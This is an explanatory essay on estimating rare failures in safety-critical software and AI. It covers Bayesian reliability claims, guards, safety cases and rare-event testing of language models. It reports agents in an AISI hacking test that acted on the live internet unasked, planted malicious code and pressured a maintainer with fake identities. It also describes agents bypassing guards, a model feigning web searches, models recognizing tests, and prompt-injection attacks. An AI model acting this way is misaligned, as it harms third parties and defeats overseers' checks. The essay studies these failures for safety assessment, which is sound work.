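Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident that a system is faultless, it then runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, and she wants to know its chance of surviving another 10,000. If a faulty version would fail every 100 hours on average, it would almost certainly have failed the test, so the pass nearly proves that the system is faultless. If a faulty version would fail only once in 100,000 hours, it would probably pass the test, but it would also probably survive the next 10,000 hours. The worst case lies between these, at one failure in about 4,100 hours. A version with that rate has a 78 per cent chance of passing the test but only a 9 per cent chance of surviving the following 10,000 hours. Combined with her initial confidence and the passed test, this rate gives the system a 96.4 per cent chance of surviving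 those hours, the lowest for any failure rate.

The table shows the guaranteed minimum for other beliefs and periods, always after 1,000 failure-free hours. For comparison, the top row gives estimates from the flat prior, which represents ignorance about the system.

| Belief in faultlessness before the test | Chance of surviving another 1,000 hours | Another 10,000 hours | Another 100,000 hours |
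|---|---|---|---|
| No design evidence (flat prior) | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% | 51.6% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90.5% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 96.4% | 95.3% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

Most of the confidence in the last column comes from the belief held before the test. Testing helps most for periods about as long as the test, and for much longer periods the guaranteed confidence falls back towards that prior belief.

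The same method shows that the expected failure rate after *t*₀ failure-free hours is at most (1 − *P*)/(*P*e*t*₀). This is Bishop and Bloomfield's ceiling with the number of faults replaced by the odds that the system is faulty. If the assessor is 95 per cent sure that the system is faultless, the ceiling is about a fiftieth of the rate that the flat prior gives. The assessor would then need 19 million failure-free hours, not a billion, to bring the expected rate down to one failure in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies that many hours in about six years.

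An assumption that looks cautious can make the assessor overconfident. If she assumed that any faulty version must fail every ten hours, she would conclude after a short test without failures that the system was almost certainly faultless. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that the worst-case failure rate also depends on what she is predicting, so she can't reuse the rate from one prediction in another.

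Allowing for the possibility that a system has no faults also helps when test results may not be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who suspects that one result may influence the next. If she is sure that the system has some fault, a very long run of passes can eventually reduce her confidence that its failure rate is low. Further passes never reduce her confidence if she thinks it 70 per cent likely that a simple reactor protection system has no faults.

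### Bootstrapping

The first passengers fly before there are six years of flying to learn from, so they depend on *bootstrapping*, the scheme already described for growing fleets, in which each period of safe service supports a claim about the next, larger one. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini worked this out for self-driving cars. As *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes their scheme, the operator expands in stages, and conservative Bayesian inference gives the minimum chance of completing each stage without a failure.

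Rushby and colleagues apply the idea to airliners. An aircraft type might make 1,000 test flights before certification and up to a billion flights in all. They calculate that if the probability of faultlessness is above 90 per cent, the chance of survival is well above that minimum as long as the flights already made exceed a tenth of the eventual total. So 1,000 test flights can support a claim about the first 9,000 or so in service, those 10,000 can support a claim about the next 90,000, and six such steps reach a billion flights.

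If we are 95 per cent confident that a system is faultless, then from the start it has at least a 95 per cent chance of completing its whole service life without a catastrophe, because a faultless system survives every step. Each step taken alone has at least a 96 per cent chance of passing without a catastrophe. Multiplying the figures for six steps gives only 80 per cent, which is too pessimistic because each figure assumes a different worst failure rate, and one system can't have all of them.

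The risk is concentrated in the early steps, when passengers could face the one in 1,000 risk calculated earlier for a model with a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) suggests reducing this risk with a backup claim. If other evidence shows that the model would crash no more than once in 10,000 flights even if the main claim is wrong, the passenger's risk falls to about one in 100,000. This evidence would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain, but regulators like to see it, and Strigini thinks they are right to want it.

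Bootstrapping has to stop after a dangerous failure, because the system is then known to be faulty. Software updates are also a problem, because evidence from the old version may not apply to the new one. Later studies carry some confidence across an update by assuming that the new version is probably an improvement, or by including a prior belief that it is faultless.

### A tested channel and a simple one

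Littlewood and Rushby found a way to combine design evidence with redundancy. Their example was the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which has two systems that can each shut down the reactor, so an accident requires both to fail on the same demand. The main system contains about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly call it faultless. The backup is hard-wired and does much less, so it is reasonable to hope that it is faultless.

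Let *p*A be the chance that the complex channel fails on a demand and *p*B the probability that the simple channel is not faultless. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about the simple channel, namely that if it has any fault at all, it fails every time the complex one does. Even so,

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ *p*A × *p*B

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid here, although it wasn't for the voting programs. A hard demand makes the complex channel more likely to fail, but it can't change whether the simple channel contains a fault, because any fault was there before the demand arrived. If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the simple one has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a fault, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. Engineers can show the first figure with a few thousand tests, while the second is a judgment about a small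 design.

This calculation treats the two probabilities as known. In practice an assessor has to estimate them, and her doubts about them may be linked. Both teams may have misunderstood what the reactor needs, for instance. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, works through their remedy, which is to add a separate probability *C* that a common cause defeats both channels:

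P(both fail on a demand) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*A × *p*B

The chapter takes *C* to be one in 100,000, the lowest figure that the British nuclear industry allows anyone to claim. The total is then about 1.1 in 100,000. The common cause accounts for ten-elevenths of that, so a better test of the complex channel would hardly change the total.

The arrangement also requires a safe state. A reactor can shut down at almost any time, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. A monitor that steps in when nothing is wrong may itself create a hazard, and Littlewood and Rushby analyse such false alarms separately. Some aircraft nonetheless have simple monitors, and some pacemakers have a basic hardware circuit behind their more complicated software.

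### What earlier products can show about the next one

All of these methods need an initial probability of faultlessness, and an obvious source for it is the record of the people who built the system. But a good process is weak evidence about its next product. Suppose that a company has built *n* similar systems and all of them were faultless. If its assessors began by treating every success rate for the process as equally likely, the probability that the next system is faultless is

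(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. Ten perfect products give a 92 per cent probability that the next will be perfect, and it takes 18 to reach 95 per cent and 98 to reach 99 per cent. Few companies have built 98 similar flight-control systems. Littlewood and Rushby also point out that a particular product can differ greatly from the average, and that assessors seldom know how much a development method improves reliability even on average. No one can be certain that the earlier products were faultless either, because a product with a fault may run for a long time without revealing it.

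Defenders of conservative Bayesian inference reasonably reply that it needs a probability of only around 90 or 95 per cent, not 99.9999999 per cent, and that a record of ten or twenty products can support that. The earlier products also need not be provably faultless. Strigini and Povyakalo show that, for the worst-case calculation, an assessor can treat a product with a long clean record as having a very small failure rate, and so replace "faultless" with "nearly faultless".

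She can also use evidence about the product itself. If engineers expect a design to contain half a fault on average before verification, and their checks are known to catch 90 per cent of faults, the expected number left is 0.05, so the probability that the product has no faults is at least 95 per cent. To reach the same probability for the program of 100,000 lines with four faults that Ladkin's figures implied, the checks would have to catch about 99 per cent. Simplicity matters so much because a simpler program tends to start with fewer faults, so its checks can miss a larger share of them.

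These replies show that 95 per cent is attainable for some products, but they don't show that anyone has established it. Rushby and colleagues regard their theory as the first scientific explanation of why aircraft software certification works, but in 2014 they were still proposing to test it. They wanted to ask certifiers to estimate how many of 100 systems that had met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of a flaw those objectives should have prevented. They also wanted to count how many systems in service had never failed in that way.

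### Why AI systems may not qualify

In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that systems with learned components "may therefore be ineligible" for conservative Bayesian inference. The formula works for any *P*, including one for a neural network, but the assessor must be able to justify her *P*, usually on the grounds that engineers understand why the design is safe. The June 2025 revision of their report drops the quoted phrase from the passage, but the substance hardly changes because they still consider a thorough understanding of AI components infeasible.

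The earlier arguments about process don't justify confidence that a language model is faultless. No developer has a series of 18 similar models that all proved faultless. If testers have already seen a model do something it must never do, and the developer has only trained it to do so less often, the probability that it is faultless is close to zero. If that probability is 1 per cent before testing, 1,000 failure-free hours guarantee only a 2 per cent chance of another 10,000 hours without failure.

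A developer could try to claim faultlessness for one narrow kind of failure, such as crossing one of Russell's red lines. A model might have no tendency to copy itself without permission, for example. But even this narrower claim is about billions of weights, and the developer would need a reason besides the tests to believe it.

### Guards

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding the AI with guards, which are simpler components that check its actions and block dangerous ones, and placing confidence in the guards rather than in the AI. In their 2025 position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, they complain that attention tends to shift from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which they consider the opposite of what is required.

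An AI agent might pay a company's bills, with a short guard program rejecting any payment above £1,000 or to an account that isn't on an approved list. If the agent attempts a forbidden payment once in 10,000 requests, and the guard has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault, then by Littlewood and Rushby's formula at most one forbidden payment per million requests will get through.

The bound holds even if the agent looks for weaknesses in the guard, because the bound already assumes that a faulty guard fails every time. But a capable agent might bypass the guard, for example by editing the list of approved accounts. An assessor has to count every such route as a fault in the guard or as a common cause, which makes a figure of 1 per cent much harder to justify.

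The guard in this example can be simple because the amount and the account number are easy to check. A guard for a self-driving car has to locate the other vehicles, which usually requires machine learning. A guard for a chatbot would have to detect whether an answer helps someone make a nerve agent, and no short program can do that. A second language model could be used as the guard, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

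Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the problem of perception. They suggest using diverse sensors and models, tightly limiting operating conditions, and adding layers of guards, in which simpler systems monitor those that use AI. Guards are a proven method when a simple rule can describe the danger, but they are still an open research problem for much of what people want AI to do.

### Formal guarantees and interpretability

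Other researchers want to justify confidence in the AI itself. Some hope to do this with a formal guarantee, which is a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification. Under the name "Guaranteed Safe AI", they hope to prove that an AI system's actions will be safe according to a mathematical model of the world. Bloomfield and Rushby call this speculative in the 2025 version of their report. Proof is well suited to a small guard, but even there the software that checks the proof may have a fault, and the specification may be wrong or incomplete. For a general-purpose AI, the specification would have to define harm, and the model of the world would have to include everything that could lead to it.

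Interpretability researchers study a network's weights and internal activity to work out how it produces its answers. If they succeeded, their work could provide the kind of evidence that code review provides for ordinary software. Suppose an assessor gives a model a 50 per cent chance of being free of a certain dangerous tendency, and an inspection method detects that tendency nine times out of ten when it is present. A clean inspection would raise her confidence that the model is free of it to 91 per cent, which is enough for conservative Bayesian inference to be useful.

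The "nine times out of ten" figure is hard to establish. Researchers can plant a tendency in a model and see whether the method finds it, but a planted tendency may be easier to find than one that arose in training. Strigini and Povyakalo describe the same problem for ordinary software. Engineers cannot be certain what share of faults a check catches because they cannot be certain how many faults there were in total.

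### Safety cases

A safety case, which is an assurance case for a claim of safety, brings these kinds of evidence together without adding any of its own. It requires a developer to state the claim and show how each piece of evidence supports it, which makes gaps easier for an outsider to find.

Sizewell B shows what this can achieve. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the plant's designers originally required the main protection software to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but nuclear industry experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the wider safety case found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the simpler backup could be credited with higher reliability. The regulators accepted the less demanding requirement, and extensive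 testing later gave evidence that the software met it.

Some of those involved seem to have reasoned that they were fairly confident of one in 10,000, so they could treat one in 1,000 as certain. Bishop and colleagues examined whether such a margin is justified. If an assessor has a doubt *x* that the failure probability is below *y*, and nothing else to go on, the worst case is that the system fails every time when she is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

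*x* + *y* − *xy*

An assessor who is 99 per cent confident that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands can claim only about one failure in 100, because she must allow for the 1 per cent chance that it always fails. To claim one in 1,000, she must be more than 99.9 per cent confident of a failure rate lower than that. Failure-free testing lowers the confidence she needs, because a system that always fails would not pass a single test.

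The same arithmetic would apply if an AI company argued that a model was very probably safe and left a margin for error. British nuclear regulators' principles require more than the supplier's own argument. A team independent of the supplier must check the finished software, and the test programme must be independently assessed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as still "nascent".

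## Experiments that estimate rare failures in language models

A safety case for a language model would have to rely heavily on test results, because developers have little evidence from the model's design. The simplest test result is a count of failures. Current models still show some dangerous behaviours often enough that about a hundred runs give a usable estimate of the failure rate.

### Counting failures directly

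In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs acted against real people and organisations on the live internet without being asked to. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

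Ten runs in 122 is 8.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4 to 15 per cent. If none of the runs had contained such an action, the classical upper bound on the rate would still have been about 2.5 per cent, or one run in 40. The 8.2 per cent is an average, and the rate differed greatly between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
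|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | up to 7% |

These intervals understate the true uncertainty because they assume that the runs were independent. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used those accounts. AISI traces most of the 19 actions it catalogued to a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

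The rate also depends on the test conditions. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as impossible to solve legitimately. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

General security monitoring, not the evaluation's own scoring, revealed the failures. It flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic, and staff then searched the records of every run. An oracle that checked only whether the agent had solved the challenge would have missed all 19 actions.

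### How reliable agents are at ordinary work

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web and working with files, and 26 customer service tasks. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose a good deal, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible on the assistant tasks.

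Their reliability score includes a measure of consistency. An agent that succeeds at a task in a share *p* of its attempts scores (2*p* − 1)² for that task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Consistency was low for every model, even though the researchers turned off deliberate randomness where they could. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

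Most of these failures are wrong or unfinished tasks, which an agent's owner might tolerate. Rabanser and colleagues separately counted rule violations, such as changing a booking without authority. The newest models broke far fewer rules than the older ones, and serious breaches were rare, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common kind. They kept rule violations out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 per cent would have an excellent average.

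The test was also far too small to show high reliability. Even if an agent had completed all 825 attempts at the assistant tasks, the result would have supported only a failure rate below about one in 275. That bound is generous because the five attempts at each task are not independent tests. If each task stood for an hour of work, Butler and Finelli's ultra-high reliability band would begin at a failure rate about 36,000 times lower than one in 275.

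The customer service benchmark also had an unreliable oracle. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its original 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, which could make even a flawless agent appear to fail. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the remaining 26 tasks.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

The car park program always produces the same bill for the same stay. A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from the likely candidates, so it can refuse a dangerous request thousands of times and then comply. Testers who ask each question only once will usually miss such a rare failure.

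Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five open models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. One request was for an email that would trick people into revealing their bank details. The researchers did not try to get around the models' training. They first recorded one answer to each request, with the model always choosing its most likely next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers at random.

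| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged more than three million answers from each model tested. If that judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to give at least one harmful answer to 63 per cent of the requests. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, because even if every answer it flagged were a mistake, and the mistakes were spread evenly over the requests, its error rate would be only about one in 50,000. The same error rate would account for 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. But a judge with that error rate could not measure a failure rate of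 one in a million.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure rate by the number of requests a model will receive. It measures the rate from 9,000 answers per model, 100 to each of 90 prompts. The result is right only if the 90 prompts match the operational profile. Even then, the sample is small for estimating rare failures. No failures in 9,000 independent answers would support only the claim that the rate is below one in 3,000, which at a billion requests a day still allows up to about 333,000 failures daily.

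### Making rare answers common

Angell and colleagues avoided sampling 10,000 answers to every question by using importance sampling, the technique that Feng and colleagues used to make dangerous driving more common in a simulator. They needed a version of the model that gives harmful answers more readily, and they made one with a method called activation steering. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then added that difference to the activity while the model was writing.

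They then sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one, as in the simulator. The weight was the answer's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times, and the unsafe version does so once in ten. In 500 samples, the original has only a 5 per cent chance of producing a harmful answer, while the unsafe version produces about 50. If each of those is 1,000 times less likely under the original, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is then 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000, which matches the original model's actual rate.

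Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 1,000 such samples with direct counts from 10,000 ordinary answers, and found that most agreed closely. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, so the same number of samples could test for about one more nine of reliability, in Karpathy's terms.

The method depends on the unsafe version giving the same kinds of harmful answers as the original. If half of the original's harmful answers were of a kind that the unsafe version almost never gives, most samples would contain none of them, and the estimate would usually be half the true figure. Angell and colleagues reduced this risk by blending the two versions and by letting the original finish answers that the unsafe version had begun. They could check estimates down to about one in 10,000 by counting harmful answers directly, but that would be impractical for an estimate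 of one in a billion.

They also found that innocent rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave with real users.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without needing an unsafe version. They regularly shift sampling towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in failure. They report that this is more efficient than direct sampling on both small and large modern models. The method depends on failures showing some early sign. If a harmful answer begins exactly like a harmless one, the method cannot favour it and loses its advantage over direct sampling.

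### Estimating the chance of a rare input

Other researchers fix the way the model answers and vary the input. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared two ways to estimate how often a random input would make a small model choose one particular token next.

One method was importance sampling, this time with a search for inputs that lead to the token. Wu and Hilton point out that this is at least as hard as finding a failure. If the search finds no such input, the estimate is likely to be zero.

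In the other approach, activation extrapolation, the researcher runs the model on ordinary inputs, records its internal activity just before it outputs a token, and fits a probability distribution to the records. She then calculates how often activity drawn from that distribution would produce the rare token, even if none of the recorded inputs did. In the first version of the method, she splits each record into the part that favours the rare token and the rest, then pairs every first part with every second part. Ten thousand records give 100 million combinations, some of which may produce the token.

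This works if the two parts vary independently. A meteorologist could similarly estimate the chance that a day is both very hot and very windy by pairing each day's temperature with the wind speeds from all the other days. The estimate would be too high if hot days tend to be calm.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested both approaches and tested a new one of their own. They used reference probabilities that Wu and Hilton had obtained by running 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight input distributions. The target tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, making them much rarer than the events in the comparison by Angell and colleagues.

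For the rarest tokens, the input searches often found nothing and gave an estimate of zero. Pairing the parts never gave zero, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method also works on the internal activity, but it searches gradually instead of pairing parts. It was less biased on average, though its errors varied more from token to token. They note that a developer worried about catastrophes may prefer the method that overestimates.

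Even 4.3 billion inputs give a poor reference value for a token with a probability of one in a billion. Such a token appears only about four times, so its measured probability has a relative standard error of about 48 per cent. Running that many inputs was feasible because the models had only one, two or four layers and predicted a single token. The inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, quite unlike real requests. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their results hold at modern scale, and they describe their method as a diagnostic that cannot certify a model as safe.

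They also describe a later method from a team that includes Wilson Wu and Hilton. It calculates a network's average output without running any samples. The method can outperform sampling on some rare events, but so far only for untrained networks with random weights.

Rare failures are harder to estimate in commercial models because outsiders cannot see the models' internal activity. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated rare behaviour in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from their answers alone. They generated prompts with a fixed mathematical rule and measured how long the answers were. Overlong answers waste money and computing power but are rarely dangerous.

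Eshra and colleagues break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose one prompt in ten produces an answer longer than 500 tokens, and one in ten of those produces an answer longer than 1,000. After five steps like this, the combined probability is one in 100,000, but the tester only has to measure probabilities of one in ten. Their method could produce an estimate with as few as 200 queries.

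A chain like this needs a behaviour that comes in degrees, such as length. A model either copies itself without permission or doesn't, so a tester would have to invent a scale for how close it came. The estimates also varied substantially with the rule that generated the prompts. Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

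All this work is recent. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues described the field as "still in its infancy" in their February 2026 paper, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*.

### Forecasting the most dangerous query

A developer who has tested a model on 1,000 queries may want to know what will happen when users send a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast this from the pattern among the most dangerous queries in the test. Their study, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, was led by researchers at Anthropic.

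For each query, they estimate the probability that the model responds with the harmful behaviour. This probability may be tiny, but it contains more information than a single pass or fail. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that one query in *n* exceeds, which is roughly the probability for the most dangerous of *n* queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, suggests that for many distributions

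−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* *n*^(−*k*)

Jones and colleagues fit *C* and *k* to the ten most dangerous queries in the test and extend the curve. The table shows an invented example with *k* = 0.125, so each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the logarithm by a quarter.

| Number of queries | Chance that the most dangerous one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in a million |
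| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 12 |

In this example, a tester who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failure. She would still learn from the forecast that a large deployment will probably include a query that causes a failure fairly often.

To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the curve to 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and predicted the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 queries to predict 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. About a third of the forecasts understated the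 risk, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits all the queries instead of the top ten.

In most of these tests, the researchers defined the harmful behaviour as one fixed sentence about making the substance, because they could calculate its probability without sampling. They also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which any answer containing a key word counted as harmful. In that test, the forecasts were right 75 per cent of the time about whether the most dangerous query would produce a harmful answer in more than half of attempts.

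The extrapolation assumes that the most dangerous queries in deployment continue the pattern of the ten most dangerous in the test. Suppose one request in a million contains an unusual phrase to which the model always responds harmfully. A test of 1,000 queries has a one in 1,000 chance of including the phrase. If the test misses the phrase, the ten most dangerous queries would give no sign of it, yet a day with a billion requests would include it about 1,000 times. The leap-day program has the same kind of fault, since it always fails when a rare condition occurs.

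Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to three orders of magnitude larger than the test, but forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six. They expect the curve to continue because the extra distance looks small on a logarithmic scale. That is plausible for queries of the same kind as those tested. But one model generated all the queries for each substance from a single instruction, so they were probably much more alike than the requests of millions of users. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the queries between test and deployment, and they warn that attackers may adapt to the model.

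### Replaying real conversations

The surest way to match the operational profile is to take test inputs from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove the last reply, and have an unreleased model write a new one. Another model grades the new replies for misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI grades real conversations in the same way and compares the results with the forecast.

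Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts against the rates measured after release, more directly than most forecasts of AI behaviour have been checked. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked up to 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the measured rate. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. For the kinds of disallowed content that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, forecasts from replayed conversations were right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for forecasts from the difficult prompts.

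For GPT-5.4, replaying gave no better forecasts overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many rates had hardly changed, which favoured that assumption. In the 11 cases where the rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replaying gave the better forecast 8 times.

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the reason, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so that neither the users nor the model had changed. Most of the error remained, so that part came from differences between the replay system and the real one. With a perfect replay system, the largest error for any behaviour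 would have been about a factor of 2.5. Littlewood and Strigini expected doubts about the test harness to dominate once tests became easy to run, and they did here.

Agents are harder to replay because they change files and send messages. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the responses of the agent's tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the simulating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool use, a judge model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Without these, the rate was 11.6 per cent.

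Replayed conversations also look like ordinary use to the model, which matters if models behave differently when tested. Outsiders can use the method with public conversations, but less accurately. The average error was a factor of 2.4 with a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data.

Forecasts from replayed conversations depend on future users behaving like recent ones, an accurate replay system, and a grader that recognizes misbehaviour. The forecasts OpenAI has checked are for failures that occur at least about once in 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues put the detection limit for new kinds of misbehaviour at about three in 100,000. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a million replays. If no such failure appeared in a million replays, that would support a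 rate below about one in 330,000, which would still allow about 3,000 failures a day at a billion requests a day.

Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions of the method could replay more of the conversations most likely to go wrong and correct for the resulting bias, which would combine real traffic with importance sampling. But they point out that a new model may have abilities the old one lacked, and conversations with the old model may never prompt the new one to use them.

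## Where AI systems break the assumptions behind test statistics

The classical bound on the failure rate assumes that tests resemble use, that the system behaves the same in both, that one result has no influence on the next, and that the oracle, which judges each result, recognizes every failure. Reliability growth models also assume that a repair removes one fault and creates none. The first assumption weakens as an AI model gains new abilities, because these change what people ask it to do, and past conversations gradually become a worse guide to future ones.

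No real program meets these conditions exactly, but a language model can violate them in ways that a conventional program can't. For example, a language model often recognizes a test, while the car park machine has no way to distinguish an invented stay from a real one.

### New uses and new instructions

Bloomfield and Rushby note that the FAA certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers. It approves software as part of a particular function on a particular aircraft, because the hazards lie in the system's surroundings. The developer of a general-purpose model typically doesn't know where customers will use it or what other components will surround it.

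Small changes in an AI system's surroundings, such as the wording of its instructions, can greatly change how often it fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, describes a test in which AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated network. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds, Astra attacked simulated targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When AISI ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A customer who writes slightly vaguer instructions than the tester did could therefore see a failure rate 30 times as high.

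Testers can partly repair this by measuring each kind of use separately. If a share *w* of requests belongs to a category in which the model fails with probability *p*, then

overall failure rate = sum of *w* × *p* over all categories

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply this idea to image classifiers. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, then estimate how often inputs from each cell will occur in use and how often the classifier will misclassify them. If the operational profile changes, the assessor can keep the misclassification rates and replace the input frequencies.

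Suppose a model fails on one in a million ordinary requests and on one in 1,000 requests from a category that makes up 0.01 per cent of traffic. Its overall failure rate is 1.1 per million. If that category grows to 1 per cent of traffic, the rate rises to 11 per million, which the assessor can calculate without running another test. But the calculation leaves out uses that nobody has thought of, and a new tool or ability tends to create such uses.

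### Hostile users

A hostile user searches for failures instead of encountering them at random. Ordinary users may almost never type an odd phrase that makes a model give out dangerous instructions, but an attacker who discovers it can put it in every request and publish it for others to copy. The number of failures then depends on how many people want the instructions, not on how rare the phrase is in ordinary use.

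Developers respond by attacking their own models. Dong and colleagues distinguish this testing, which aims to find as many failures as possible, from testing that aims to estimate a failure rate. A red team that finds 50 ways to make a model misbehave gives its developer 50 things to fix, but doesn't measure how often users will encounter them. OpenAI likewise warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts don't represent those in average traffic.

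A tester can still measure how well a model resists a given attacker with a given number of attempts. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, tried 1,810 attacks on Astra. Each attack used text from a third party, such as a web page, containing instructions meant to hijack the agent reading it. On average, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

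The 8.5 per cent figure applies only to 15 attempts. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and each attempt independent, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed about 45 per cent of the time. If Astra always fell for 8.5 per cent of the attacks and never for the rest, further attempts would not help. The figure also depends on who is attacking. For one set of tests, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking program it had kept out of Astra's training. This is a sensible check on whether the defence works against unfamiliar attacks, but one program can't represent every attacker who will try after release.

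### Behaviour that depends on a trigger

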